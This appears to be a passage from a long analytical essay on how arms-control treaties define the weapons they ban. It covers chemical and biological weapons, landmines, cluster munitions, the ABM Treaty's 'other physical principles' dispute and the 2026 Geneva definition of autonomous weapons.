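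On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that Western intelligence agencies had found Russian forces using the gas to drive soldiers into the open and then shoot them. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy said the Ukrainian report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

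Using CS tear gas to drive soldiers out of a trench and shoot them is a method of warfare on any reading, and Russia has not claimed otherwise, so the dispute is entirely about evidence. An army that fires white phosphorus at a trench can say that its smoke shells fall outside Protocol III, but one that drops CS there has to deny having done it. If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, though, the clearer rule has not restrained Russian troops much. Tear gas works well against dugouts, so armies have a real incentive to break this rule, unlike the ban on undetectable fragments.

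### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union helped to draft the biological convention and was one of its three depositary governments, which keep the official text. At about the time the treaty entered into force, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that hid a large part of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention clearly banned it, because weapons are not a peaceful purpose, but it was difficult to prove what the institutes were for.

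In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and when Soviet doctors presented this account in the United States in 1988, several American scientists found it plausible. People can catch anthrax by eating infected animals, and those running a secret weapons programme would naturally choose diseases that have an innocent explanation.

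Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. This proved only that spores had escaped. The biological convention lets a state keep anthrax to develop vaccines, and the team estimated that the leak could have been smaller than a gram, an amount any vaccine laboratory might hold. The best evidence of purpose came from insiders such as Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989.

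The biological convention's text has one gap, which concerns standby production plants. Soviet planners relied heavily on factories that could start making agents if war threatened, but an idle fermentation tank is not an agent, and arguably not "equipment" designed to use one. The chemical convention covers production plants by requiring each state to declare and destroy any facility it has designed, built or used since 1946 to make Schedule 1 chemicals for weapons, or to make any other weapons chemical that has no lawful use above one tonne a year in that country.

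Quantities can reveal purpose when inspectors can measure them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq. They learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals, but Iraqi hospitals needed only about 200 kilograms a year. Faced with this discrepancy, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The inspectors applied the biological convention's test of types and quantities, but their powers came from the Security Council after Iraq's defeat, not from the convention.

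### Judging intent without proof

States have disagreed even about what counts as "biological". In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Denmark and the Netherlands replied that the convention did not cover insects, as Bijl and colleagues report, so the discussion was partly about whether the article applied. In 2022 Russia alleged at the Security Council that Ukraine was hosting American-backed weapons programmes, and other governments called the claim disinformation. An inspectorate might have tested the claim, or at least made it harder to invent.

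Bijl and colleagues want to keep the definition but stop trying to prove intent directly. Assessors would instead rate each research or production site on four indicators. Technical risk includes holding dangerous agents without a good reason. Executive oversight covers whether senior staff and a safety committee supervise the work. Negligence covers missing safety plans and staff checks, and transparency covers hidden protocols or a refusal to accept audits. Each indicator is rated from Tier 1 (sound practice) to Tier 4 (signs of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence), and assessors can average the four ratings. An overall Tier 4 could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues hope governments will accept a graded rating more easily than an accusation of making weapons.

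Averaging the ratings looks like a mistake. A site rated Tier 4 for technical risk and Tier 1 on the other three criteria averages 1.75, which is better than Tier 2, the level for research that is likely peaceful but has uneven safety practices. A competent weapons programme could aim for this result, since committees and safety plans cost little compared with laboratories. A poor country's public health laboratory, on the other hand, might look suspicious because it lacks paperwork. The paper acknowledges that risk and recommends that any ratings come with help for poorer countries. Transparency is probably the most useful of the four criteria. Biopreparat would have done badly on it, but so would many lawful defence laboratories.

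The proposal also depends on states letting the assessors in, which they have resisted for decades. Talks on a binding verification system for the biological convention began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A review conference set up a new working group in 2022. The group is due to make recommendations on seven subjects, which include compliance and verification but not the definition in Article I. Its ninth session, in August 2026, adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress on a body to advise on new science, stayed far apart on controls over transfers of materials and know-how, and had five negotiating days left. The group's deadline is December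 2026, and the next review conference is in 2027.

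## Landmines and cluster munitions: turning effects into a technical test

Landmines and cluster munitions have no peaceful use, so a treaty can ban them regardless of why somebody owns them. Their harm falls largely on civilians, often years after a war, but inspecting a weapon in a depot does not reveal that harm. Because the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions ban possession as well as use, their negotiators had to translate the harm into features that someone could check on an unused weapon.

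### Why the mine ban dropped "primarily"

Unlike most weapons, which a soldier aims and fires, an anti-personnel mine is set off by its victim. According to the ICRC, this usually happens when someone steps on the mine, handles it, or disturbs a tripwire attached to it. The trigger cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and it keeps working after the army has left. The negotiators used this trigger as a proxy for the harm.

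The 1996 protocol on mines had defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Campaigners objected that if a mine destroys tanks but also explodes when a person walks into it, its owner can say its primary purpose is to destroy tanks. The US Army had defended its LCMS laser in much the same way.

Supporters of the word "primarily" had a respectable reason for it. Many vehicle mines carry an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when an enemy tries to lift or disarm it. Because a person triggers that explosion, a strict definition might have banned these mines. Germany and several other states declared in 1996 that "primarily" was meant to exempt them.

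In February 1997, representatives of 111 governments met in Vienna to discuss what a ban should contain. According to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, the organisation's first point there was that the definition had to be unambiguous. The final treaty replaces "primarily", a word every government could interpret loosely, with a narrow, explicit exception. The treaty covers any mine designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person and to injure or kill. Under the exception, a mine designed to be set off by a vehicle "as opposed to a person" does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device.

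At the Oslo negotiations that September, the United States sought to widen the exception in the definition so that it could keep some anti-tank weapons with anti-personnel components. The other delegations firmly rejected any significant change to the draft, according to the Arms Control Association, and the United States did not sign the treaty. Participants told the Acronym Institute that the definition of a mine was among the hardest points in the talks, even apart from the American demands.

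The treaty still uses the word "designed", but applies it to the trigger, which an inspector can examine. For example, the treaty permits the Claymore, a curved plate that fires steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets it off by remote control, but bans it if a tripwire does.

### A vehicle mine with a tripwire

Suppose an army has a mine with enough explosive to wreck a truck, and the manufacturer lists it as an anti-vehicle mine. Soldiers fit it with a tripwire and stretch the wire across a farm track, where either a truck or a farmer on foot would set it off.

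Some governments, including Britain, France and Germany, have held that the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover vehicle mines, whatever their fuze, and that any limits on them belong in the conventional weapons convention. The treaty's text gives this view some support because it treats mines designed for vehicles separately, and "designed" can naturally refer to the maker's intent, as it does in the protocol on incendiary weapons. The negotiators also chose not to ban vehicle mines because armies were not ready to give them up.

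The International Campaign to Ban Landmines judges a mine by how it functions. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* sets out the campaign's position that a vehicle mine is banned if its anti-handling device can explode from "an unintentional or innocent act". The wording of the 1997 treaty helps the campaign's case. The 1996 protocol defined an anti-handling device as one that reacts to tampering. The 1997 treaty added attempts to "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine, which would not describe a farmer who stumbles over it.

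The campaign has the better reading, at least for tripwires, which are an easier case than sensitive anti-handling devices. A tripwire sets off the mine rather than protecting it, so the exception for anti-handling devices does not apply. A mine that reacts to both trucks and pedestrians is also hard to describe as designed for a vehicle "as opposed to" a person. If the label decided whether a mine was banned, a government could keep any mine by renaming it.

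The limits of this reading are less clear. A pressure fuze that needs the weight of a truck is plainly lawful, but one that needs less weight might also react to a heavy man running. The treaty sets no minimum weight or pull, and it has no court to set one, so an inspector could measure exactly how sensitive a fuze is and still not know whether the mine was banned.

### From unacceptable harm to three blanks

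A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters smaller explosive submunitions over an area. Riordan, in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, explains that one large bomb dropped on an airstrip leaves a single crater, which the enemy can quickly fill, whereas a cluster munition may leave hundreds. He attributes the humanitarian objection to the wide area the weapon covers, which makes it likely to hit civilians along with soldiers, and to the many unexploded submunitions it leaves behind, which act much like mines.

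During Israel's war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006, up to four million submunitions landed in Lebanon. Thousands failed to explode, making fields, schools and markets dangerous. The parties to the conventional weapons convention still could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway began separate talks. In February 2007 the participating states declared they would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

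States immediately read this effect-based definition in different ways. *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012) describes about fifteen "Like-minded" states, mostly American allies, which thought the definition covered only some cluster munitions and hoped to keep their own. A much larger group, which organisers privately called the Teetotals, consisted mainly of developing countries with no such weapons and saw no reason to permit any.

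The first draft treaty, in May 2007, seemed to suit the Like-minded because it tied the ban to unacceptable harm. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash of the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, worried that later drafts would sort the weapons into good and bad ones. They lobbied the organisers to define the whole category, ban it, and only then consider what to leave out. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador in charge of the definition, came to agree, partly because this approach made the discussion easier to structure.

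The next draft, in November, dropped the words about unacceptable harm. It defined a cluster munition as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions, and added that the term "does not mean the following", followed by three blank entries. Any state that wanted to keep a weapon now had to persuade the conference to add an exclusion for it.

Under the general law of war, a weapon's critics usually have to show that it is indiscriminate by nature. Critics of cluster munitions had been failing to do this since the 1970s, because the owners could always describe a lawful use, such as an attack on a tank column in an empty desert. The new draft instead presumed that anything with explosive submunitions was banned. Norway had already begun to put the burden of proof on the weapons' defenders. In 2007, American diplomats told Norwegian officials that the weapons had military value and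 reported home that Norway was "asking us to prove it", but Borrie found no sign that they did.

### The one per cent claim

Many states proposed exempting weapons that rarely failed, usually defined as those with a failure rate below 1%. Their usual example was the Israeli-designed M-85, a submunition with a mechanical device meant to destroy it if it did not explode on landing. Britain had the M-85 in service.

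At the Vienna conference in December 2007, Norwegian People's Aid, the bomb disposal expert Colin King and Norway's defence research establishment presented a study of M-85s that Israel had fired into southern Lebanon the year before. The study also used data from Norwegian tests of nearly identical submunitions. The failure rate was about 10%, ten times the claimed figure. The defence research establishment is a government institute and was producing evidence against a type of weapon its own army held, which might ease suspicion of a study co-written by a campaigning organisation, Norwegian People's Aid.

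Riordan explains why test results are so much better than results in war. Testers fire at suitable ground in good conditions. In combat, crews fire in haste, and submunitions get caught in trees, land in soft soil or on roofs, or have their fall cushioned by earlier explosions. A treaty could require tests in mud and woodland, but the weapon's owner would normally run the tests and choose the conditions. New Zealand pointed out in its notes for the next conference that nobody had proposed a way to measure reliability objectively.

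Even an actual dud rate of 1% would not have been enough, because the number of duds also depends on how many submunitions an army fires. At that rate, four million submunitions would leave 40,000 duds. According to the study, all duds are dangerous to the people who clear them and to those who live nearby, so a submunition whose self-destruct device failed was no safer than one without the device.

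Britain and Switzerland still argued for M-85-type weapons at the Wellington conference in February 2008. King presented the findings again and campaigners questioned the proposals closely, and by the end few delegations found the proposals credible. The 10% figure came from one type of submunition and did not prove that every self-destruct device performed as badly, but the new presumption did not require such proof. The M-85 was supposed to be the reliable one, and its owners had no comparable field data to defend it.

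### Five conditions

At the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, the remaining proposals would have exempted weapons with few submunitions, weapons that a crew aims directly at a target, weapons with self-destruct devices, or weapons with target sensors. MacKay's solution was to combine several of these features and require all of them.

The convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes any munition that meets five conditions. The German SMArt 155 and the French F.1 "Ogre" are both 155 mm artillery shells, but only the SMArt 155 meets all five (for the shells' specifications, see Borrie, *Unacceptable Harm*, 2009).

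| Condition | SMArt 155 | F.1 "Ogre" |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Two | 63 |
| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg | Yes | No, 244 g |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target | Yes, an armoured vehicle | No |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Has a self-destruct device, but the shell has already failed |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Makes no difference |
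| Result | Permitted | Prohibited |

Self-deactivation means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently, so a dud eventually cannot explode. It is a backup in case self-destruction fails.

The first three conditions deal with area effects. One Ogre shell covers 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, an area larger than a football pitch, and puts everyone there at risk. The two submunitions in a SMArt shell each search for a vehicle. The limit on the number of submunitions also reduces the danger from duds, even if the electronics are less reliable than the makers say. If a tenth of all submunitions failed, a hundred Ogre shells would leave 630 duds and a hundred SMArt shells would leave 20.

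Any one condition would have been easy to satisfy. Britain's helicopter rockets each carried nine M-73 submunitions, just under the limit of ten, but the submunitions were small and had no sensors. Spain had a weapon with electronic fail-safe devices and made a last attempt to exempt it on that ground, but failed.

The negotiators also looked for loopholes in the definition. American aircraft in Vietnam had released bomblets from dispensers attached to the aircraft, without any bomb or shell around them. Ireland feared that such a system would not count as a "munition" that releases submunitions, so the convention covers it separately.

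Some of the numbers reflect existing arsenals as much as evidence about harm. France wanted to keep its APACHE missile, which attacks runways with heavy submunitions, and the 20-kilogram ceiling allows this. The Irish president of the conference, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, and his team settled on the lower limit of 4 kilograms around midnight on 27 May, after an evening of private meetings. As with the 400-gramme limit of 1868, the harm is no different just above either weight than just below it. No army seems to want a shell that scatters forty submunitions of 21 kilograms, but such a shell would be lawful.

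The convention includes its reasons in the definition itself. Article 2(2)(c) introduces the five conditions as features a munition has "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the dangers of unexploded submunitions. Some campaigners argued that a weapon could therefore meet all five conditions and still be banned if it caused these effects in practice. This reading is generous, since under the text a munition that meets the five conditions is not a cluster munition. But other governments could at least cite the wording if a sensor weapon performed badly.

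The convention also excludes munitions designed to release smoke or flares, so white phosphorus smoke shells fall outside this treaty too.

### How much did the burden of proof achieve?

Borrie thinks the M-85 study settled the argument over who had the burden of proof. MacKay held open meetings, let campaigners and the ICRC take part, and asked King for a technical opinion when delegates made doubtful claims. His definition banned nearly every submunition weapon the participating states had in service.

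Public pressure seems to have mattered as much as the evidence. Britain defended the M-85 for months after the study appeared, but gave way during the Dublin conference. British newspapers were covering the issue daily, and Prime Minister Gordon Brown wanted a treaty. On 28 May he told his negotiators to support a ban on every cluster bomb in British service. Britain also obtained a last-minute exclusion for air defence munitions, which Borrie calls baffling. The conference evidently required less proof for a few requests from states it wanted to keep.

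The United States, Russia and China, which had the most to lose from a ban, stayed away from the Dublin negotiations. All three belong to the conventional weapons convention, which held its own talks on cluster munitions, drawing on much of the same evidence. Those talks ended without agreement in 2011, after more than fifty states refused a text they considered too weak. Reversing the burden of proof helped governments that already wanted a treaty to agree on a strict one, but it could not make the major owners give up their weapons.

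The presumption also mostly ended with the negotiations, whereas the chemical convention's test of purpose continues to apply. A manufacturer whose new shell meets the five conditions does not have to show that civilians will be safer.

### Leaving the treaties

EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Anti-personnel landmines* reports that 164 states had ratified the mine ban by September 2024. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left, with Poland's withdrawal the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, and allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), a Deutsche Welle story, attributes Europe's return to mines to the Russian threat. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) puts that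 convention's membership at 124 countries and reports a rise in civilian casualties.

Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links this partly to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines.

The five states left the mine ban because they wanted to be free to use a weapon they knew it forbade. A different definition would not have kept them in. Even with "primarily" restored, an ordinary mine that explodes under a footstep would still count as an anti-personnel mine.

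An exception for threatened borders might have kept the five states from leaving. The United States asked for one in 1997 to cover the Korean Peninsula, but later dropped the request. Neither treaty allows reservations, by which a state joins but opts out of particular rules, so a government that wants a minefield on one border has to leave altogether. All five states still belong to the 1996 protocol, which allows them to lay anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. A border exception, however, would have allowed the same minefields as the withdrawals do, and other states could have claimed it too.

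The clear definition did affect how these five governments left the treaty. Under a looser text, a government could have bought dual-purpose mines, called them anti-vehicle mines and stayed in. Instead, the five had to give six months' notice and defend the decision in public, which gave other states a chance to object.

A longer notice period might have delayed them further, but Ukraine's experience suggests that such clauses have limited force in a war. If a state is fighting when its notice expires, the mine ban postpones its withdrawal until the conflict ends, so Ukraine could not lawfully leave. It instead announced that it had "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow.

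## The missile defence treaty and weapons not yet invented

The Dublin negotiators were sorting weapons that armies already owned, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty also had to deal with weapons that nobody had built. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 26 May 1972 to limit defences against strategic missiles, the long-range nuclear missiles that each country aimed at the other. Both governments expected that if one side built such defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them. The treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.

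These limits would have meant little if a party could escape them by inventing a defence that used no interceptor missiles. The American delegation wanted to prevent that but did not know what the new technology would be.

### "Currently consisting of"

Article II, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, defines an ABM system by its function, as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or their parts in flight. It then lists the technology of 1972, describing such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. A missile or radar counts as an ABM component if a party built and deployed it for that role or tested its type "in an ABM mode".

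Two other articles rely on this definition. Article III forbids deploying ABM systems or components, apart from the permitted missiles, launchers and radars. Article V forbids developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. The parties could still test fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges.

Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), covers future systems "based on other physical principles" whose parts could substitute for the three listed components. If the parties created such systems, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" in a permanent joint commission and to agreement by amendment. The 1868 declaration contained a similar promise but did not provide for a permanent body to hold the discussions.

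The State Department (1972) told President Nixon that, under the combined texts, a laser able to shoot down strategic missiles would be an ABM system because of its function. Article III did not list lasers among the things a party could deploy, so neither side could deploy one unless both agreed to amend the treaty. A device that assisted a radar was allowed if it could not replace the radar. The explanation was less explicit about whether a party could test a laser in space, and this became the main dispute thirteen years later.

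### The broad reading and the narrow reading

In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme of research into missile defences, including lasers in orbit. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of systems using new physical concepts, and restricted only their deployment. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had written an opinion supporting this broad reading.

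On the broad reading, the list in Article II is complete. A laser is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar, so it falls under Statement D and not Article V. Both governments accepted that the word "created" in Statement D could include research, development and testing. Statement D therefore seems to allow such work and to require agreement only before deployment. Sofaer's side added that if Article II already covered every future technology, Statement D would be unnecessary.

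On the narrow reading, "currently" shows that the list describes only the systems of 1972. A space-based laser for shooting down strategic missiles is therefore an ABM system, and Article V forbids testing it. Statement D still has a use, because a party could lawfully develop a laser at a fixed site on a test range and would then need a procedure to seek permission to deploy it.

The narrow reading fits the text better. Statement D bans nothing by itself and only makes limits open to discussion. McFarlane accepted that the treaty banned a party from deploying a laser, but that ban has to come from Articles I and III, which apply to "ABM systems" as Article II defines them. If the term covers lasers in those articles, it can hardly exclude them in Article V. Statement D also uses the term "ABM systems" for the future devices.

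Sofaer had a better argument from history. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*, he insisted that the Soviet negotiators had never agreed to American proposals to ban testing and development of such defences. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan on arms control, partly supported him. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Nitze wrote that the record showed the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, and that the Soviet Union had resisted and reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment. He recalled in *Broad Interpretation* that the delegation could not define components whose technology it did not understand, so it tried to ban any device that could substitute for the listed ones, and "in that, we failed"; Statement D was the compromise.

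John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, remembered the negotiations differently. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Nitze in early 1987 that the word "currently" made clear that Article II covered future systems. He also recalled a joint working group agreeing that Article V covered new technologies. Nitze replied that the Soviet member had spoken only of "future systems", which might mean new models of old technology. Nitze had recently reviewed the documents, which Rhinelander had not looked at for fifteen years. But Nitze's point was only that the Soviet member had been unclear, which is weak evidence that the Soviet side had rejected the narrow reading.

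In March 1987 Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published a three-part rebuttal of Sofaer's opinion. He argued that Sofaer had misread the Senate's 1972 ratification debate, the two governments' later practice and the secret negotiating record. Nunn admitted that the record contained "some ambiguities", but he did not think they were serious enough to show that Nixon's officials had made one agreement with Moscow and presented a different one to the Senate. Sofaer conceded that his review of the ratification debate had been "incomplete".

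Nunn's strongest argument was probably the one about ratification, because senators can consent only to the treaty that the government explains to them. The negotiating record was less useful, and a senator writing in the New York Review of Books judged that both men's use of it had "resolved nothing".

By then the two governments had switched positions. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet Union now argued that Statement D could not authorise anyone to create exotic systems. American officials defended the freedom to create them, which Soviet negotiators had wanted in 1972.

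Nitze had also seen a risk for the United States in reading sentences separately. Another agreed statement limited large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, to a "potential" of three million. The potential is the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres, so a radar emitting 30,000 watts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. The statement exempted radars for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet Union said that this was the purpose of a huge radar it was building at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Washington called the radar a violation, but that complaint depended on reading the exemption in light of the whole treaty. (The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.)

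### Why it paid to call a weapon new

The broad reading gave a party more freedom to test a weapon that worked on a new principle. The Pentagon soon claimed this freedom for a weapon that was not obviously new, a small interceptor that would orbit the earth and destroy missiles by crashing into them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had "no doubt" that such systems were "exotic", according to a letter in the State Department's published records.

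Nitze examined the reasoning that would justify a test of the interceptor. The weapon looked like an ordinary interceptor missile, which Article V banned from space. The Pentagon argued that it relied on other physical principles because it found its target by infrared and ultraviolet light instead of radar. But the United States had been developing an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972, and nobody at the time thought it was exempt. If the new weapon was not an ABM interceptor, Article VI forbade giving it the ability to stop strategic missiles.

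Nitze asked what Washington would say if the Soviet Union put a new guidance system on Galosh, the interceptor that protected Moscow, and then claimed that most of the treaty's limits no longer applied. The lawyers also disagreed about which principles counted as "other". Some counted only principles that scientists did not understand in 1972, while the administration counted any principle that the listed components did not use, however old.

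Sofaer himself urged caution. In *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the "Broad" View*, he wrote that the treaty did not define a component based on other physical principles, and that the broad reading would help only with certain tests of certain devices. In December 1987 the White House was still asking him to rule on whether interceptors that crash into their targets qualified as such components.

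Nitze and the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov had discussed a technical solution, which was to list the new technologies and set thresholds for each, with separate ones for continuous and pulsed lasers, much as the treaty did for radars. Tests below a threshold would be allowed, and the parties would agree on which tests above it counted as ABM tests. This would have been easier to apply than the phrase "other physical principles", but it was possible only because engineers by then knew roughly what a laser weapon would look like. The two governments never adopted such a list.

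Political decisions settled the dispute in favour of the narrow reading. Reagan called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept his programme within the narrow one. Congress used its control of the budget to confine missile defence tests, in its defence act for 1988, to a plan that fitted the narrow reading. In July 1993 the Clinton administration formally endorsed that reading, under which the bans on mobile and space-based systems applied "without regard to the technology utilized", in the words of a chronology from the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

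The restraint required little sacrifice at the time. Nitze had noted in 1985 that the traditional reading allowed the whole planned research programme, which would cost $26 billion over five years. Officials and lawyers could argue over the wording for years, but the dispute therefore doesn't show whether the wording would have stopped a government with a working laser ready to test.

### Speeds and distances

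The treaty did not limit defences against shorter-range missiles, and these defences became more important after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. But Article VI forbade giving them the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them in an ABM mode. The rule originally addressed American negotiators' fear that the Soviet Union would upgrade its thousands of anti-aircraft missiles in this way.

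The treaty never defined what made a missile strategic. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the parties had counted as strategic a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s both sides had retired such missiles, while China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. A defence against the Chinese missile could therefore look like a banned defence against strategic missiles.

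The United States proposed a threshold based on a target speed of 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 kilometres per second. The treaty would cover a defence only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy targets faster than the threshold. Russia wanted a threshold of 3 kilometres per second for both targets and interceptors. It objected that a defence might be able to stop strategic missiles even if nobody had tested it against one.

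In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two statements that combined these approaches.

| | Interceptor up to 3 km/s | Interceptor above 3 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum target speed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum target range in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| If tests stay within these limits | The system complies with the treaty | Each country still judges whether its own system complies |
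| Space-based interceptors | Never in this category | Banned |

The agreement created a presumption for slower interceptors. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement Relating to the Treaty* (1997) says that a system whose tests stay within the limits "shall be deemed" to lack the ability to counter strategic missiles. The system might still have that ability, but the other parties had agreed not to dispute the point.

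The negotiators had to rely on tests because nobody could tell from the hardware whether an interceptor could hit a strategic missile. That depends on the interceptor's speed, sensors and software, and on the warning it gets from distant radars. Only a nuclear attack would fully demonstrate the ability. But satellites and radars could observe test flights, and generals are reluctant to depend on a defence that has never hit a realistic target. The negotiators therefore used the speed and range of the test target as proxies for what the defence could do.

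Later events partly supported Russia's objection. The United States had certified a planned naval missile defence as compliant, although its interceptor would probably exceed 3 kilometres per second. In November 2020, a much-improved descendant of that interceptor destroyed a target built to imitate an intercontinental missile. The improvements took two decades, but a ban that applies only after a successful test can come too late to prevent the capability.

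Governments also set the limits to fit the weapons they wanted. The US Army's main regional interceptor flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, just under the limit. In 1972 a Pentagon official had told the Senate that tests of ordinary air defences should use targets no faster than 2 kilometres per second, well under half the 1997 limit for targets. Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, said at the signing that the parties would have to revisit the agreements as technology evolved, according to the Arms Control Association's *SCC Parties Sign Agreements On Mulitlateralization, TMD Systems*.

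The negotiators gave up on distinguishing strategic from regional interceptors in space. A State Department fact sheet in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) calls it "difficult if not impossible" to tell them apart in orbit. The agreement therefore banned both, along with lasers or other devices that could replace them. The ban was deliberately over-inclusive, and the parties lost little because none was close to deploying a regional defence in orbit.

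The agreements never entered into force, because the US Senate did not vote on them. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required by the treaty, which ended on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He wanted to defend the whole country against small attacks, and Article I forbade a nationwide defence under any interpretation. The system the United States then built used interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, the same technology as on the 1972 list.

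The treaty allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a similar clause for a limit on AI training, but suggests four months' notice because a rival could build a large data centre in about that time.

### "Comparable in destructive effect"

An older definition covers future weapons by their effect. In August 1948 the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction, which lay outside its remit, as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to these. The definition appears in Tuzmukhamedov's account of the biological convention, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

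This wording avoids the problem of "other physical principles", because a new weapon qualifies however it works. It also differs from the general purpose criterion, which covers new chemicals and germs according to the purpose for which they are held. The comparison is difficult to apply because the definition accepts very different weapons as yardsticks. An atomic bomb can destroy a city, while a single shell of mustard gas may kill nobody. The definition also does not say whether to count deaths, damage or the area affected, or whether to judge one device or a whole arsenal.

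The Soviet Union proposed a general treaty in 1975 to ban new weapons of mass destruction. Western governments replied that states should negotiate a separate ban on each new weapon once they could identify it, since nobody could verify a ban on an unknown one. The General Assembly reaffirmed the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction in 1977, but states never agreed on the general treaty. The definition has been easy to keep because, like the St Petersburg preamble, it bans nothing by itself.

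## Autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human action. Some of these weapons are old and simple. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* includes landmines and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Newer ones use AI to recognise targets, and nobody knows what later ones will use, so the people drafting rules for them face much the same problem as the missile defence negotiators of 1972.

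States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the convention that also covers incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Blanchard wrote this year, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, that they had not fully agreed on a definition. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts adopted a report that contains one. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries backed it.

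### The Geneva description

The group worked from a draft of June 2026. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the draft's central sentence, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with "technological components" that can, with no operator stepping in, identify a target, select it and engage it. To identify a target is to work out what a detected object is, to select it is to choose it for attack, and to engage it is to apply force. A system must do all three to meet the definition. Norway, which had wanted identification to be an alternative to the other two, called this requirement a big concession.

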